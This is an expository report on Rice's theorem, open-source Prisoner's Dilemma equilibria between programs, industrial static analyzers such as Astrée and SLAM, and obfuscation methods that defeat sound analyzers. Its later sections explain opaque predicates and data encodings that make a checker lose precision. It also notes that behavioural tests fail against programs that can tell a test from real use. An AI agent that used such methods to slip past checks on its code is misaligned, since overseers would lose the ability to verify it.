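# Program analysis despite Rice's theorem, and what it teaches about reading an opponent's code

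## Rice's theorem and games between programs that read each other

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the study of which problems an algorithm can solve. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University. Roughly, it rules out any general method for determining what a program does from its text. Software companies still run analyzers every day that prove useful facts about large programs, such as that a division by zero can never occur. This is possible because the theorem covers less than its reputation suggests and because the analyzers are designed with compromises.

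The theorem also matters in game theory, when two programs play a game and each can read the other's source code before moving. Whether the opponent will cooperate is a question about what a program does, and the opponent's author may want to hide the answer.

### What the theorem states

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on the function that a program computes, that is, on which output (if any) follows from which input. For example, "returns 0 on every input" is semantic, but "contains an if-then-else statement" is not, because you can add a useless if-then-else to any program without changing the function it computes. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

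By Rice's theorem, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always stop with a correct answer about whether the program has that property.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program *a* ever stops when it runs on a given input *i*. No algorithm can decide this for every *a* and *i*. If some algorithm H could, we could write a program *d* that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts on its own text. *d* then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". When run on its own text, *d* would halt exactly when H outputs that it does not, so H would be wrong about *d*.

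Next, suppose an algorithm A decides some semantic, non-trivial property. Consider the program that loops forever on every input, and assume it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property, which A decides equally well.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program *b* has it. To find out whether *a* halts on *i*, write a new program *t* with two steps:

1. Run *a* on *i* and throw away the result.
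2. Run *b* on the input that *t* received, and return what *b* returns.

If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* always reaches step 2 and computes the same function as *b*, so it has the property. If *a* does not halt on *i*, then *t* never returns anything, like the endless loop, so it lacks the property. Running A on *t* would therefore solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so A cannot exist.

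*t* places ordinary behaviour behind a computation whose outcome the analyst cannot predict. An author who wants an analysis to fail can write code like this on purpose.

Rice's theorem applies only to an algorithm that must handle every program, so many kinds of analysis remain possible. A reader can still see that a program consisting of the single line "return C" returns C. An analyzer can accept only programs from a restricted class, such as programs without loops. It can also give one-sided answers, for example by running a program and reporting "halts" if it stops. Such a report is always right, but the analyzer never answers if the program runs forever. It can instead stop at a deadline and output "unknown". The theorem also does not cover syntactic properties, which concern a program's text. For example, a computer can always check whether two files are identical.

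### The Prisoner's Dilemma with open source code

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard test case for programs that read each other. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In a common version, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation (R, the reward) and 1 for mutual defection (P, the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (T, the temptation) and the cooperator gets 0 (S, the sucker's payoff).

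| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player: D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

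In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs a move, C or D. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers whose software agents decide whether to open private disk space to public use. More recent interest has come from AI, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points to AI agents whose source code other agents might be able to read.

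Cooperation is now possible in equilibrium. The oldest construction is a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Tennenholtz extended the idea to other games by showing that programs that compare texts and punish any deviation can sustain every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff the others could limit that player to.

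*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the exact-copy agent in four works, by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz. Howard called it MIRROR in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and learned only as the paper went to press that McAfee had the same result in an unpublished article. Much of the later literature calls it CliqueBot.

It is not obvious that such a program can exist when it receives only the opponent's text, since a program cannot simply store a full copy of itself: the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on. Howard solved this with a trick from mathematical logic. The program consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the first part of the opponent's text matches the quoted passage and that the rest is the quoted passage again, inside quotation marks. Only an exact copy passes.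 Howard then imagined a tournament with five MIRROR programs and five that always defect, in which everyone plays everyone else once. With the payoffs above, each defector scores 9 and each MIRROR scores 17. (Howard's own figures were 9 and 13, because he set the reward for mutual cooperation at 2.)

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The exact-copy agent is unexploitable but very fragile. Howard noted that inserting a few spaces and updating the quoted passage to match produces a second self-recognizing program that defects against the first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) makes the same point about adding a comment, and about two agents written in C++ and Python. Barasz and colleagues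 write that a population of such agents would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

The natural repair is to cooperate with any program that behaves the same way, however it is written. Nakayama tried this in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000), but computing the same function as a given program is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no program can test for it in general. Nakayama instead used a syntactic test, which fixes a finite set of instructions that have no effect and counts two programs as kin if both come from one ancestor by adding such instructions at the end. A program can check this by stripping the padding and comparing what remains, and kin then cooperate with each other. This lets a program recognize infinitely many texts as partners instead of one, but not programs that compute the same function by a different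 route.

Nakayama also found that matching an opponent's behavior but not its text can be worse than mutual defection. Suppose *x* cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and *z* is a different program that computes the same function. Then *z* cooperates with *x*, because *x* cooperates when given its own text, but *x* defects because *z*'s text is different. So *z* gets 0 and *x* gets 5.

### One input or every input

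A reader that goes beyond comparing texts can try to answer two different questions about its opponent's behavior. The one-input question is what the opponent will do when given the reader's own source code. The all-inputs question is what the opponent will do on every input it could receive.

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a reader only needs to know whether the opponent returns C on one particular input. Without further rules this is undecidable, because "returns C on this input" is a non-trivial semantic property. But if the rules require every program to answer within N steps, a reader can run the opponent on that input for N steps and look at the output. Rice's theorem does not apply here. Two programs can compute the same function at different speeds, so "returns C within N steps" is not a semantic property.

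Most versions of the program game have a rule to deal with programs that might never stop. Howard required an answer within a fixed time or number of steps. Tennenholtz allowed only loop-free programs, which always stop. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) allowed arbitrary programs but reduced a player's payoff slightly with every step of computation and gave a payoff of zero to a program that never stops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions a simpler convention, which treats running forever as a default move such as defection.

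If two programs each run the other to find out its move, each run contains another run, and neither finishes. A step limit stops the regress but does not let both programs predict each other this way, because a program that must answer within N steps cannot run an opponent for N steps and still have time to act on the result. Only the program with the larger budget can then predict the other. Howard considered a program on a fast computer that forecasts a slower opponent's move and plays the same move. Against it, the slower player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does best to cooperate. But for every such forecaster, there can be another with a larger budget that forecasts its moves.

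Other agents search for proofs about the opponent instead of running it. One is DUPOC(k), which defects unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*). Such agents also face a circularity, since each must reason about an opponent that reasons about it.

The all-inputs question arises whenever someone has to approve a program before knowing what inputs it will get, as app store operators do, and anyone who runs a stranger's code on their own machine. No algorithm can answer it in general, even for programs guaranteed to stop. Given any program *a* and input *i*, we can write a player *v* that, on an input of n characters, runs *a* on *i* for n steps, then defects if *a* has stopped and cooperates otherwise. This player always answers promptly, but it cooperates on every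 input exactly when *a* never halts on *i*. An algorithm that could decide "always cooperates", even just for programs known to stop, would therefore solve the halting problem.

A single limit of N steps for all inputs makes the question decidable, because a program can read at most N characters in N steps, which leaves only finitely many cases to check. With binary input and N = 300, there are more cases than atoms in the observable universe.

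Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a player who sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs cannot detect a deviation on any other input. They add that testing can deter opportunism only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real interaction. A deviation outside the test set takes little effort to program. For example, the player *v* may cooperate on every input of up to a million characters and defect on all longer ones.

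Nakayama has a similar result. Deciding whether an opponent is a kinship-recognizing program would require confirming its response to infinitely many other programs. Even a one-sided test is impossible, because no procedure can reliably confirm every program that has this property, or every program that lacks it.

### Verdicts and errors

Readers of code usually have to act on the results of an analysis. In this report, a gate is a rule that grants something, such as cooperation, execution or a place in a software store, only to code that passes an analysis.

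| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sound analyzer | Every "proved" is true. The analyzer may still output "unknown" about a program that has the property. |
| Complete analysis, for a given program | The analysis loses no precision on that program, so it raises no false alarm there. |
| "Unknown" | The analyzer stopped without a proof. The program may have the property or lack it. |
| False acceptance | The gate passes code that lacks the required property. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reader cooperates with a defector and gets 0 instead of 1. |
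| False refusal | The gate turns away code that has the required property. Two programs that would each have rewarded cooperation can end up with 1 each instead of 3. |

A gate that accepts only programs that a sound analyzer has proved to have the required property never accepts a program that lacks it. If the property is semantic and non-trivial, and the gate must give a verdict on every possible program, Rice's theorem implies that the gate also refuses some programs that have the property. How many it wrongly refuses, and who is harmed as a result, are open questions.

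Authors use "sound" and "complete" differently, so it helps to check their definitions when reading the literature. In some security papers, a bug-finding tool is sound when every alarm it raises is real and complete when it misses no bug, which nearly reverses the usage in the table. Logicians apply both words to proof systems. Duclaux and colleagues call a system sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves every statement that holds in all of its models.

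In ordinary software engineering, false refusals are a nuisance that engineers can fix. Many industrial analyzers use abstract interpretation, which computes a superset of a program's possible behaviours. When the result is "unknown", the engineer can simplify a loop or add a check until the proof goes through. An opponent, however, may want the proof to fail, or may want the analyzer to return a false "proved", and can study the analyzer before writing any code. Methods that work on code by cooperative engineers may therefore not work on code by an opponent.

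## How analyzers prove facts by over-approximation

Abstract interpretation is a method for computing facts that hold in every run of a program, without running it. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977. An analyzer computes a set that includes every value a variable can take, plus some it can't, because this larger set is easier to describe than the exact one. If no value in the larger set causes an error, the program is free of that error.

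### The method step by step

A concrete state of a program is the value of every variable at one moment. Each point in the program text has a set of concrete states that can occur there, over every run on every input. To prove that a division never fails, an analyzer only has to show that the divisor is nonzero in every state that can occur at that point.

An abstract domain is a collection of simplified descriptions of such sets. Intervals, a basic example, keep only a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so [2, 7] means that the variable's value is somewhere from 2 to 7. The analyzer computes a description for each point in the program.

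For an assignment, the analyzer applies the operation to the whole interval. If x lies in [2, 7], then after x := x − 1 it lies in [1, 6]. If x instead lies in [2, 7] at a test such as "if x > 4", the analyzer follows one branch with [5, 7] and the other with [2, 4]. When the branches meet again, it joins their results into the smallest interval that contains both. Joins can lose precision. If x is 0 after one branch and 10 after the other, the join is [0, 10], which includes 5 even though x is never 5 there. Intervals also ignore relations between variables. After y := x and z := x − y, z is always 0, but if x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic only gives [−1, 1] for z.

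Loops are harder because the number of passes may depend on the input. The analyzer takes the interval on entry to the loop, sends it through the test and the body once, joins the result with the entry interval, and repeats. It stops when another pass adds no new values. The interval is then a fixed point, which means that it contains every possible value on entry and that a pass starting with a value in the interval cannot produce one outside it.

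For some loops, the analyzer's intervals never stop growing. If x starts at 0 and grows by 1 on each pass of an endless loop, the intervals are [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. When a bound keeps moving, widening forces the sequence to end by pushing the bound to infinity or to the next number on a list of thresholds. Here the result is "0 or more", which another pass of the analysis does not change. The analyzer can then make further passes, called narrowing, to tighten a bound that widening pushed too far.

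A "proved" verdict is true because each step of the analysis keeps every state that the corresponding instruction can produce. The fixed point contains the state in which the program enters the loop. If it contains the state before a pass through the loop, it also contains the state after that pass. By induction, it contains the state after any number of passes. So if the interval for a divisor excludes 0, no run divides by 0. If the interval includes 0, the analyzer raises an alarm, whether the program can produce that value or the approximation added it.

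### Two programs that compute the same result

Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, in *Abstract Extensionality* (2020), illustrate the loss of precision with two short programs:

```
P:   x := 10;   while x > 0 do x := x - 1
Q:   x := 10;   while x > 1 do x := x - 2
```

Both end with x = 0. Interval analysis proves this for P but not for Q.

In P, the first instruction gives [10, 10]. The whole interval passes the test x > 0, and the body turns it into [9, 9]. Joining this with the entry interval gives [9, 10]. The next pass gives [8, 10], and so on down to [0, 10]. Of that interval, only [1, 10] passes the test. The body turns it into [0, 9], and the join with [10, 10] gives [0, 10] again, which is the fixed point. The program leaves the loop when x is 0 or less, and the only such number in [0, 10] is 0, so the analyzer has proved that x = 0 after the loop.

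In Q, the intervals at the loop test are [10, 10], [8, 10], [6, 10], [4, 10], [2, 10] and [0, 10]. The test x > 1 then lets through [2, 10], the body gives [0, 8], and the join gives [0, 10] again. Q leaves the loop when x is 1 or less, so the analyzer can conclude only that x lies in [0, 1] after the loop.

In a real run of Q, x takes the values 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. It is never 1, but an interval cannot leave out the odd numbers. If the next line of each program divided 100 by x − 1, the analyzer would raise a false alarm for Q and none for P. By the earlier definition, interval analysis is complete for P and incomplete for Q. An abstract domain that also tracked whether a number is even would prove x = 0 for Q as well.

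A third program by Bruni and colleagues starts at −9 and adds 2 while x is negative. It ends at 1, and interval analysis again gives [0, 1], so the analysis can give the same result for programs that compute different things. It also gives different results for P and Q, which compute the same thing, so "Interval analysis proves that x = 0" is not a semantic property and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Anyone can check whether a program has this property by running the analyzer, including the program's author before submitting it.

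### Astrée and flight control software

Researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris and the French research agency CNRS began developing Astrée, an analyzer for C programs, in the early 2000s. Astrée proves the absence of run-time errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and access beyond the end of an array.

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes an analyzer adapted to one family of programs, control software that repeatedly reads inputs, computes outputs and waits for the next clock tick. A general-purpose analyzer would not have been precise enough. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that if 5% of the checked operations in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, examining them by hand would take several person-years.

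They began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so in principle every alarm was false. They traced alarms to their causes, then either made a calculation more precise or added an abstract domain. A single fix typically removed dozens of alarms, sometimes hundreds. On their main program, 132,000 lines of C, false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. The analysis took 1 hour and 40 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time.

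Digital filters, which smooth a stream of sensor readings, needed a domain of their own. On each cycle, a filter rotates and slightly shrinks the region that contains its possible values. If the analyzer encloses this region in a box, some corner of the rotated box always sticks out, so the box is not a fixed point. An ellipse is. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005), in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, point out that even a user who supplies the correct bounds for a filter's output cannot help an analyzer that has only intervals, because the bounds do not survive a pass through the loop. With the additional domains, they reported no false alarms at all on three programs:

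| Lines of code | Analysis time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 46 minutes | 0 |
| 226,000 | 3 hours 57 minutes | 0 |
| 400,000 | 11 hours 48 minutes | 0 |

Reaching zero alarms is a long process. Two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, recorded it in *Astrée* (2007) for a control program of about 200,000 lines. The first run produced 467 alarms. Many came from one piece of code that the program used repeatedly. At each use, the computed range of a variable grew by a factor of 200 or more. No available setting helped, so the Astrée team added an option to widen less often, which reduced the alarms to 327. The engineers then had the analyzer treat each table position separately at one place in a widely used interpolation function, which left 11 alarms.

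At least one of the 11 alarms was real. The code checked that two hardware registers held large enough values, then read both registers again and divided by their sum. Hardware can change a register between two reads, so the sum could be zero. Delmas and Souyris report that they eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

They had to examine every alarm, because Astrée analyzes the program as if it stops wherever an error occurs. Suppose a program writes to position i of a four-element array, where i may be anything from 0 to 10, and then divides by x, which is 1. Astrée warns about the write but not about the division, even though a write beyond the end of the array could overwrite x with 0. An unexamined alarm can therefore hide other errors, and the result is a proof only once somebody has dealt with every alarm.

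### SLAM and Terminator

Microsoft wanted to know whether device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware, follow the rules of the Windows driver interface. For example, a driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. In *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011) describe SLAM, the engine they built to check such rules, and Static Driver Verifier (SDV), the tool Microsoft made from it.

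SLAM builds a new abstraction for each driver and rule. It translates the driver into a Boolean program, which has the same branches, loops and calls but only true-or-false variables. Each variable stands for a condition such as "the lock is held". Where a branch depends on anything else, the Boolean program can take either branch. It therefore includes every path the driver can take, and more. If none of its paths breaks the rule, the driver obeys the rule.

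If some path breaks the rule, SLAM checks whether the real driver could take that path. Suppose a driver acquires a lock if x > 0 and later, with x unchanged, releases it if x > 0. The first Boolean program has no variable for x > 0, so it has a path that skips the acquire but performs the release. The real driver can't take that path, because x > 0 would have to be both false and true. SLAM rules out the path by adding "x > 0" as a variable, and the next attempt succeeds.

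These refinements can go on forever, so when the SDV team tested 100 drivers against 80 rules, they stopped any run that reached 20 minutes. Over 97% of the 8,000 runs still ended with either a proof or a bug. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran SDV on its drivers after all its other tools, and SDV found another 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

The largest driver in the test had about 30,000 lines, and SLAM could not handle programs of several hundred thousand lines. Its proofs also depended on stubs, which are simplified stand-ins that people wrote for the Windows functions a driver calls. If a stub leaves out something the real function can do, the proof does not cover that behavior.

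Terminator, another tool from Microsoft Research, works on the halting problem itself. It tries to prove that a driver's routines always return control to Windows. The classic way to prove that a loop ends, which goes back to Alan Turing, is to find a whole number that decreases on every pass and cannot go below zero. In program P, x is such a number. A single number like this can be hard to find for more complicated loops, so Terminator looks for several.

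Suppose a loop runs while x and y are both positive. Each pass either lowers x by 1 and sets y to whatever the user types, or lowers y by 1. Neither variable falls on every pass, but over any stretch of one or more passes, x has fallen if the loop took the first option at least once, and otherwise y has fallen. This is enough to prove the loop ends. Terminator builds such arguments piece by piece. When it finds a path the current argument does not cover, it looks for another number that falls along that path.

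Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) ran Terminator on 23 Windows drivers of up to 35,000 lines and found 8 termination bugs. Run times ranged from 5 seconds to 44 hours. The tool also reported 65 false bugs, mostly for loops that walk along linked lists, because it could not track the lists' length. Hurd's *Proof Pearl* formalizes the method in higher-order logic and proves that whenever the analysis succeeds, the program terminates, so Terminator's proofs of halting for many real programs are correct.

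### Tools that ignore some behaviour on purpose

Infer, an open-source analyzer from Meta, and Coverity, a commercial one, have the more modest aim of pointing programmers to likely bugs in ordinary software. Programmers stop reading reports if too many are false, so the developers of these tools accept some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. In an example from Brown University's 2025 course *Topics in Programming Languages*, a Java method receives a text string that may be missing and reads its length without checking, and Infer flags the line. A program may still have such a bug even if Infer flags nothing.

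Many analyzers that their developers call sound have gaps too. Livshits and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of made unsound choices on purpose. The paper proposed the word "soundy" for an analyzer that over-approximates most of a language but deliberately ignores certain features that experts know are hard to analyze.

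Their main example is eval, a JavaScript function that runs a piece of text as code. A sound analyzer would assume that eval can do anything. After a single call, it could establish almost nothing about the program's variables, and tracking large, vague sets of possible values would slow it down. So a practical analyzer may treat eval as doing nothing unless it can determine the text in advance. This is a large omission, because few sizable JavaScript programs avoid eval. Java analyzers often do something similar with reflection, which lets a program choose at run time which code to call.

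Livshits and colleagues defend this as good engineering, provided developers state what they leave out. They argue that many uses of analysis, including code completion, bug finding and security analysis, can tolerate a missed behaviour. The argument is convincing for code completion and for finding accidental bugs, since an honest programmer does not deliberately put mistakes in code the analyzer ignores. It is much weaker for security, because an attacker can read the list of ignored features and use them to hide harmful code.

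Astrée avoids the problem by accepting only a subset of C. The version Cousot and colleagues described in 2005 excluded dynamic memory allocation, unbounded recursion and C libraries. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them, also restricts what it accepts.

### Where these tools stand in 2025 and 2026

Companies still use sound analysis for safety-critical software. In *Astrée for C/C++*, AbsInt, which sells Astrée, lists an April 2025 release that also covers C++ and data races, in which parallel parts of a program interfere with each other. According to AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis*, Airbus has used the tool since 2003, including for the A380, and newer users include the car supplier Bosch and the nuclear company Framatome. AbsInt adds that in 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found only two tools that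 met its criteria for sound analysis, one of them Astrée. For C++ code that does not follow the strict style of safety-critical software, AbsInt recommends a simpler rule checker.

A competitor, TrustInSoft (2026), announced in April that its sound analyzer could now use AI to generate stubs and test drivers, the code that calls the functions under analysis. This can save a lot of manual work, but the proof then depends on the AI-written stubs, just as SLAM's proofs depended on human-written ones.

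Microsoft has moved away from proof for Windows drivers. In its *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, the Windows driver team retired SDV despite its low rate of false alarms and made CodeQL its main analysis tool for drivers. CodeQL treats code as a database that developers query for suspicious patterns. Microsoft used to require results from SDV or an older tool to certify drivers for Windows Server, but now requires only CodeQL results. The team chose CodeQL because it works on more kinds of driver projects and makes new checks easier to write, though they acknowledged that it could not yet match SDV's checks.

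### What the successes depend on

All of these projects had help from the people who wrote the code. Airbus engineers gave Astrée the range of every sensor input and an upper limit on the number of cycles. They also rewrote or removed some assembly-language functions and inserted statements that the analyzer accepts as true, for example that a sine lies between −1 and 1. A false statement could produce a false "proved", but Airbus had no reason to supply one, since its engineers wanted to find errors before an aircraft flew.

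The developers also knew in advance what kind of program they would analyze. A tool had generated most of the flight control code from diagrams, so the same patterns recurred, and a fix for one pattern worked throughout the program. But Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program can make the analyzer too imprecise to be useful, and the supplier then has to adapt it again. They conclude that customers must give the supplier detailed information about their programs, along with representative examples.

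When a proof failed, someone could change either the analyzer or the code. Blanchet and colleagues had to change the analyzer, because industrial constraints ruled out even small changes to library functions that would have made the code easier to analyze. Microsoft could change the code. It fixed every bug that SDV found in its own drivers, and it also created a new driver interface, the Windows Driver Framework. The designers wrote SDV's rules alongside the interface, and if a rule was awkward to express, they tried to restructure the interface. SDV failed to reach a result in 3.5% of checks on drivers for the older interface, compared with 0.04% for the new one. The share of reported defects that were real was 90% on the older drivers and 98% on the new ones. The new interface was also simpler in general, so not all of the improvement came from designing it for verification.

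A programmer who gets a false alarm on Q can rewrite it as P, but one who wants the analysis to fail can just as easily turn P into Q. Bruni and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of abstract domains, an algorithm can rewrite any program in this second way.

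## What a hostile author can do to a sound analyzer

A hostile author writes code to make an analyzer fail or give a wrong answer. The author can run the analyzer on draft after draft and submit whichever works best. If the analyzer is sound, the author can always get the answer "unknown" but, under three assumptions, can never get a false "proved".

### Which programs an analyzer handles precisely

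An analysis that is complete for a program returns, for every set of inputs, the best description of the true results that its abstract domain can express. It can still raise a false alarm on a question that the domain cannot express. For example, an interval analysis can raise one when checking whether x differs from 5, because no interval represents "anything except 5".

*Analyzing Program Analyses* (Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, 2015) defines the completeness class of a domain as the set of programs for which the analysis is complete. A program's author can move it out of this class without changing what it computes. In one of the paper's examples, the analyzer records only the sign of each number. If y is 2 and z is 3, it finds that y * z is positive, because the product of two positive numbers is positive. The expression y * (z − 1) + y has the same value, 6, but the difference of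 two positive numbers can have any sign, so the analyzer cannot determine the result's sign.

They proved that no algorithm can list exactly the programs in the completeness class, or exactly the programs outside it. This holds for every non-trivial domain that a computer can work with. (A domain is trivial if it keeps every detail or if its only description is "don't know".) The result is stronger than undecidability. Halting is undecidable, but a computer can list the programs that halt by running all programs in parallel and writing down each one that stops.

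Giacobazzi and colleagues developed a method that can confirm completeness for some programs, and they suggest using it to rank alarms. If the analysis is complete for a program, an alarm about that program is certainly real, so alarms without a completeness proof should rank lower. This makes sense for honest code, but a hostile author could push the alarm for a real defect down the list by adding harmless code that spoils the completeness proof.

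### Obfuscation as lost precision

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to analyze. Companies use it to protect their software from copying and tampering, so in the obfuscation literature the attacker is usually the person reading the code.

Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Dalla Preda, in *Maximal incompleteness as obfuscation potency*, model this reader as an abstract interpreter. An obfuscation is strong or weak only relative to a particular reader, and it works if it makes that reader's analysis incomplete for the program. For example, a sign analyzer can work out the sign of a * b from the signs of a and b. The obfuscated version starts at 1, adds a to it b times, then subtracts 1. If a is negative and b is positive, the first addition combines a positive and a negative number, and the analyzer loses the sign. A reader who runs the same code with a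 = −2 and b = 3 still sees −6.

An analyzer that answers "don't know" to everything is complete for every program, so completeness is not quite what a gate needs. In *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, De Sutter (2025) describes a more recent proposal to check whether the analyzer can still establish more than a chosen minimum, which for a gate is the required property.

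De Sutter also objects that the theory covers only whether an analysis succeeds or fails, while real reverse engineers succeed eventually and obfuscation can only delay them. This objection matters less for a gate that runs a fixed analyzer with a deadline, because a long enough delay has the same effect as a failure.

### Turning any program into one that raises false alarms

The rewriting algorithm of Bruni and colleagues uses a gap in the analyzer's domain. For example, no interval contains 1 and 3 but not 2. Take the program x := x + 1, and let y be an unused variable whose value is 0. The algorithm produces this version:

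```
if x = 1 or x = 3 then
    if not (x = 1 or x = 3) then  y := 2; x := 0
    else  x := x + 1
else  x := x + 1
```

The two tests contradict each other, so no run reaches the assignments y := 2 and x := 0. The new program always adds 1 to x, like the old one. Suppose that x is 1 or 3 at the start. An interval analyzer then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with x in [1, 3].
2. The first test lets 1 and 3 through. The smallest interval that contains both is [1, 3], so 2 is included again.
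3. The second test removes 1 and 3 and leaves 2. The analyzer therefore treats the dead branch as reachable, and that branch ends with x = 0 and y = 2.
4. The other two branches give [2, 4] and [3, 3] for x.
5. Joining all three branches gives x in [0, 4] and y in [0, 2].

For the original program, the analyzer finds that x lies in [2, 4] and y is 0. If the next line divides by x, the analyzer passes the original but raises a false alarm on the rewritten version.

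The second test is an opaque predicate, a condition whose value the obfuscator knows in advance but is hard for an analyzer to determine. The same trick works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If x is the length of the opponent's source code, and we replace the dead assignments with "return D" and x := x + 1 with "return C", the resulting player always cooperates, but an interval analyzer can conclude only that it returns C or D.

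This trick is easy to counter, because an analyzer that tracked small sets of numbers instead of intervals would detect that the branch is dead. The author would then need a gap in the new domain, and Bruni and colleagues prove that there always is one. For each number k, a computer can check whether a program is in the set of programs still running after k steps on input 0. If a domain could describe all of these sets exactly, it could also describe their overlap, because the domains covered by the proof can describe the overlap of any sets they describe. But the overlap is the set of programs that never halt on input 0, and no algorithm can check membership in that set. A useful domain has only descriptions that a computer can check, so there must be at least one of the original sets that it cannot describe exactly.

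The theorem has several conditions:

- A computer can check whether a given state fits a given description.
- The domain is not trivial, and it has a description for "no state at all", which the analyzer uses for unreachable code.
- Describing a set of states adds no information about variables that the set does not involve. This lets the author pick an unused variable, like y, on which the dead code has a visible effect.
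- The analyzer handles each single test and assignment as precisely as its domain allows, and it does not use widening.

Most standard domains, including intervals, meet the condition on variables. The condition on precision favors the analyzer, so an analyzer that is less precise on single instructions or uses widening does no better. For the remaining non-trivial domains, Bruni and colleagues prove only that the analyzer gives different results for at least one pair of equivalent programs.

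Every computable function therefore has an implementation that defeats the analyzer, so a hostile author does not have to give up any functionality. The author adds two tests and a second copy of the program. The theorem guarantees only that the analyzer loses precision about something, which may not be the property the gate checks. The author can target that property by choosing dead code that violates it, such as "return D".

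### Changing control flow or changing data

The construction changes control flow, which is the order in which instructions can run. An author can also disguise the data by encoding a number and decoding it later. Bruni and colleagues give an example in which x is at least 1. The encoding leaves 1 unchanged and adds 1 to every larger number, so the encoded values are 1, 3, 4, 5 and so on. The decoding reverses this, but it would turn a 2 into −10. The best interval for the encoded values is "1 or more", which includes 2, so after decoding the analyzer concludes only that x is −10 or more.

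This method needs a set that the domain can describe exactly, here "1 or more", but whose encoded version it cannot. Bruni and colleagues prove that, for domains that describe each variable separately, disguising data fails if no such pair of sets exists.

For example, suppose an analyzer has only two descriptions, "unreachable" and "any values". No encoding can confuse it, because it never tracked values in the first place. Dead code still can. This analyzer can prove that the line after an endless loop is unreachable. Now replace the loop with the following code:

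```
if x ≠ 5 then
    if x = 5 then  do nothing
    else  loop forever
else  loop forever
```

The program still never gets past this point, but the analyzer cannot prove that "do nothing" is dead code, so it treats the next line as reachable.

Changes to control flow have a different weakness, since a reader who runs the program many times may notice that some instructions never execute. In practice, obfuscators combine both methods.

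### Why no tool can remove every false alarm

An honest author might want the opposite tool, which would take any program and return an equivalent one that the analyzer handles precisely. Bruni and colleagues prove that no such tool exists for a non-trivial domain if the analysis always stops without widening, as sign analysis does. Such a tool would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts on some input, we could convert the program and analyze the result. The analysis would always stop, and because it would be precise, it would report that the end of the program is unreachable exactly when the program never halts.

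An algorithm can rewrite any program so that the analyzer loses precision on it, but no algorithm can reverse this for every program. Honest authors can still write code that the analyzer handles precisely from the start, or repair a particular program by hand. No one yet knows which functions have a version that the analyzer can handle precisely.

A gate may need less than full completeness, because the only inputs that matter may be the ones the program will actually receive. Carpenter and Giacobazzi, in *Elusive but Coverable* (July 2026), study this weaker property, local completeness, which requires precision only for one fixed set of inputs. They judge a program by the best description the domain allows of the function it computes, so programs that compute the same function always get the same verdict.

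In their example, the possible inputs are 0 and 10. The program returns 100 on input 7 and runs forever on every other input, so it never returns anything on the possible inputs. But the interval [0, 10] includes 7, so even the best interval analysis lists 100 as a possible output, and the program is not locally complete.

Now suppose that on input 7 the program first runs another program *m* and returns 100 only if *m* halts. This modified program is locally complete exactly when *m* never halts. An algorithm that listed all locally complete programs could therefore be used to list all programs that never halt, which is impossible. A similar construction shows that no algorithm can list all programs that are not locally complete. Both results assume at least one possible input and a non-trivial domain that cannot describe the set of inputs exactly.

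The paper's positive result is that the locally complete programs have a decidable covering, which is a set of locally complete programs that contains at least one program for every function they compute. A computer can check whether a given program belongs to the covering.

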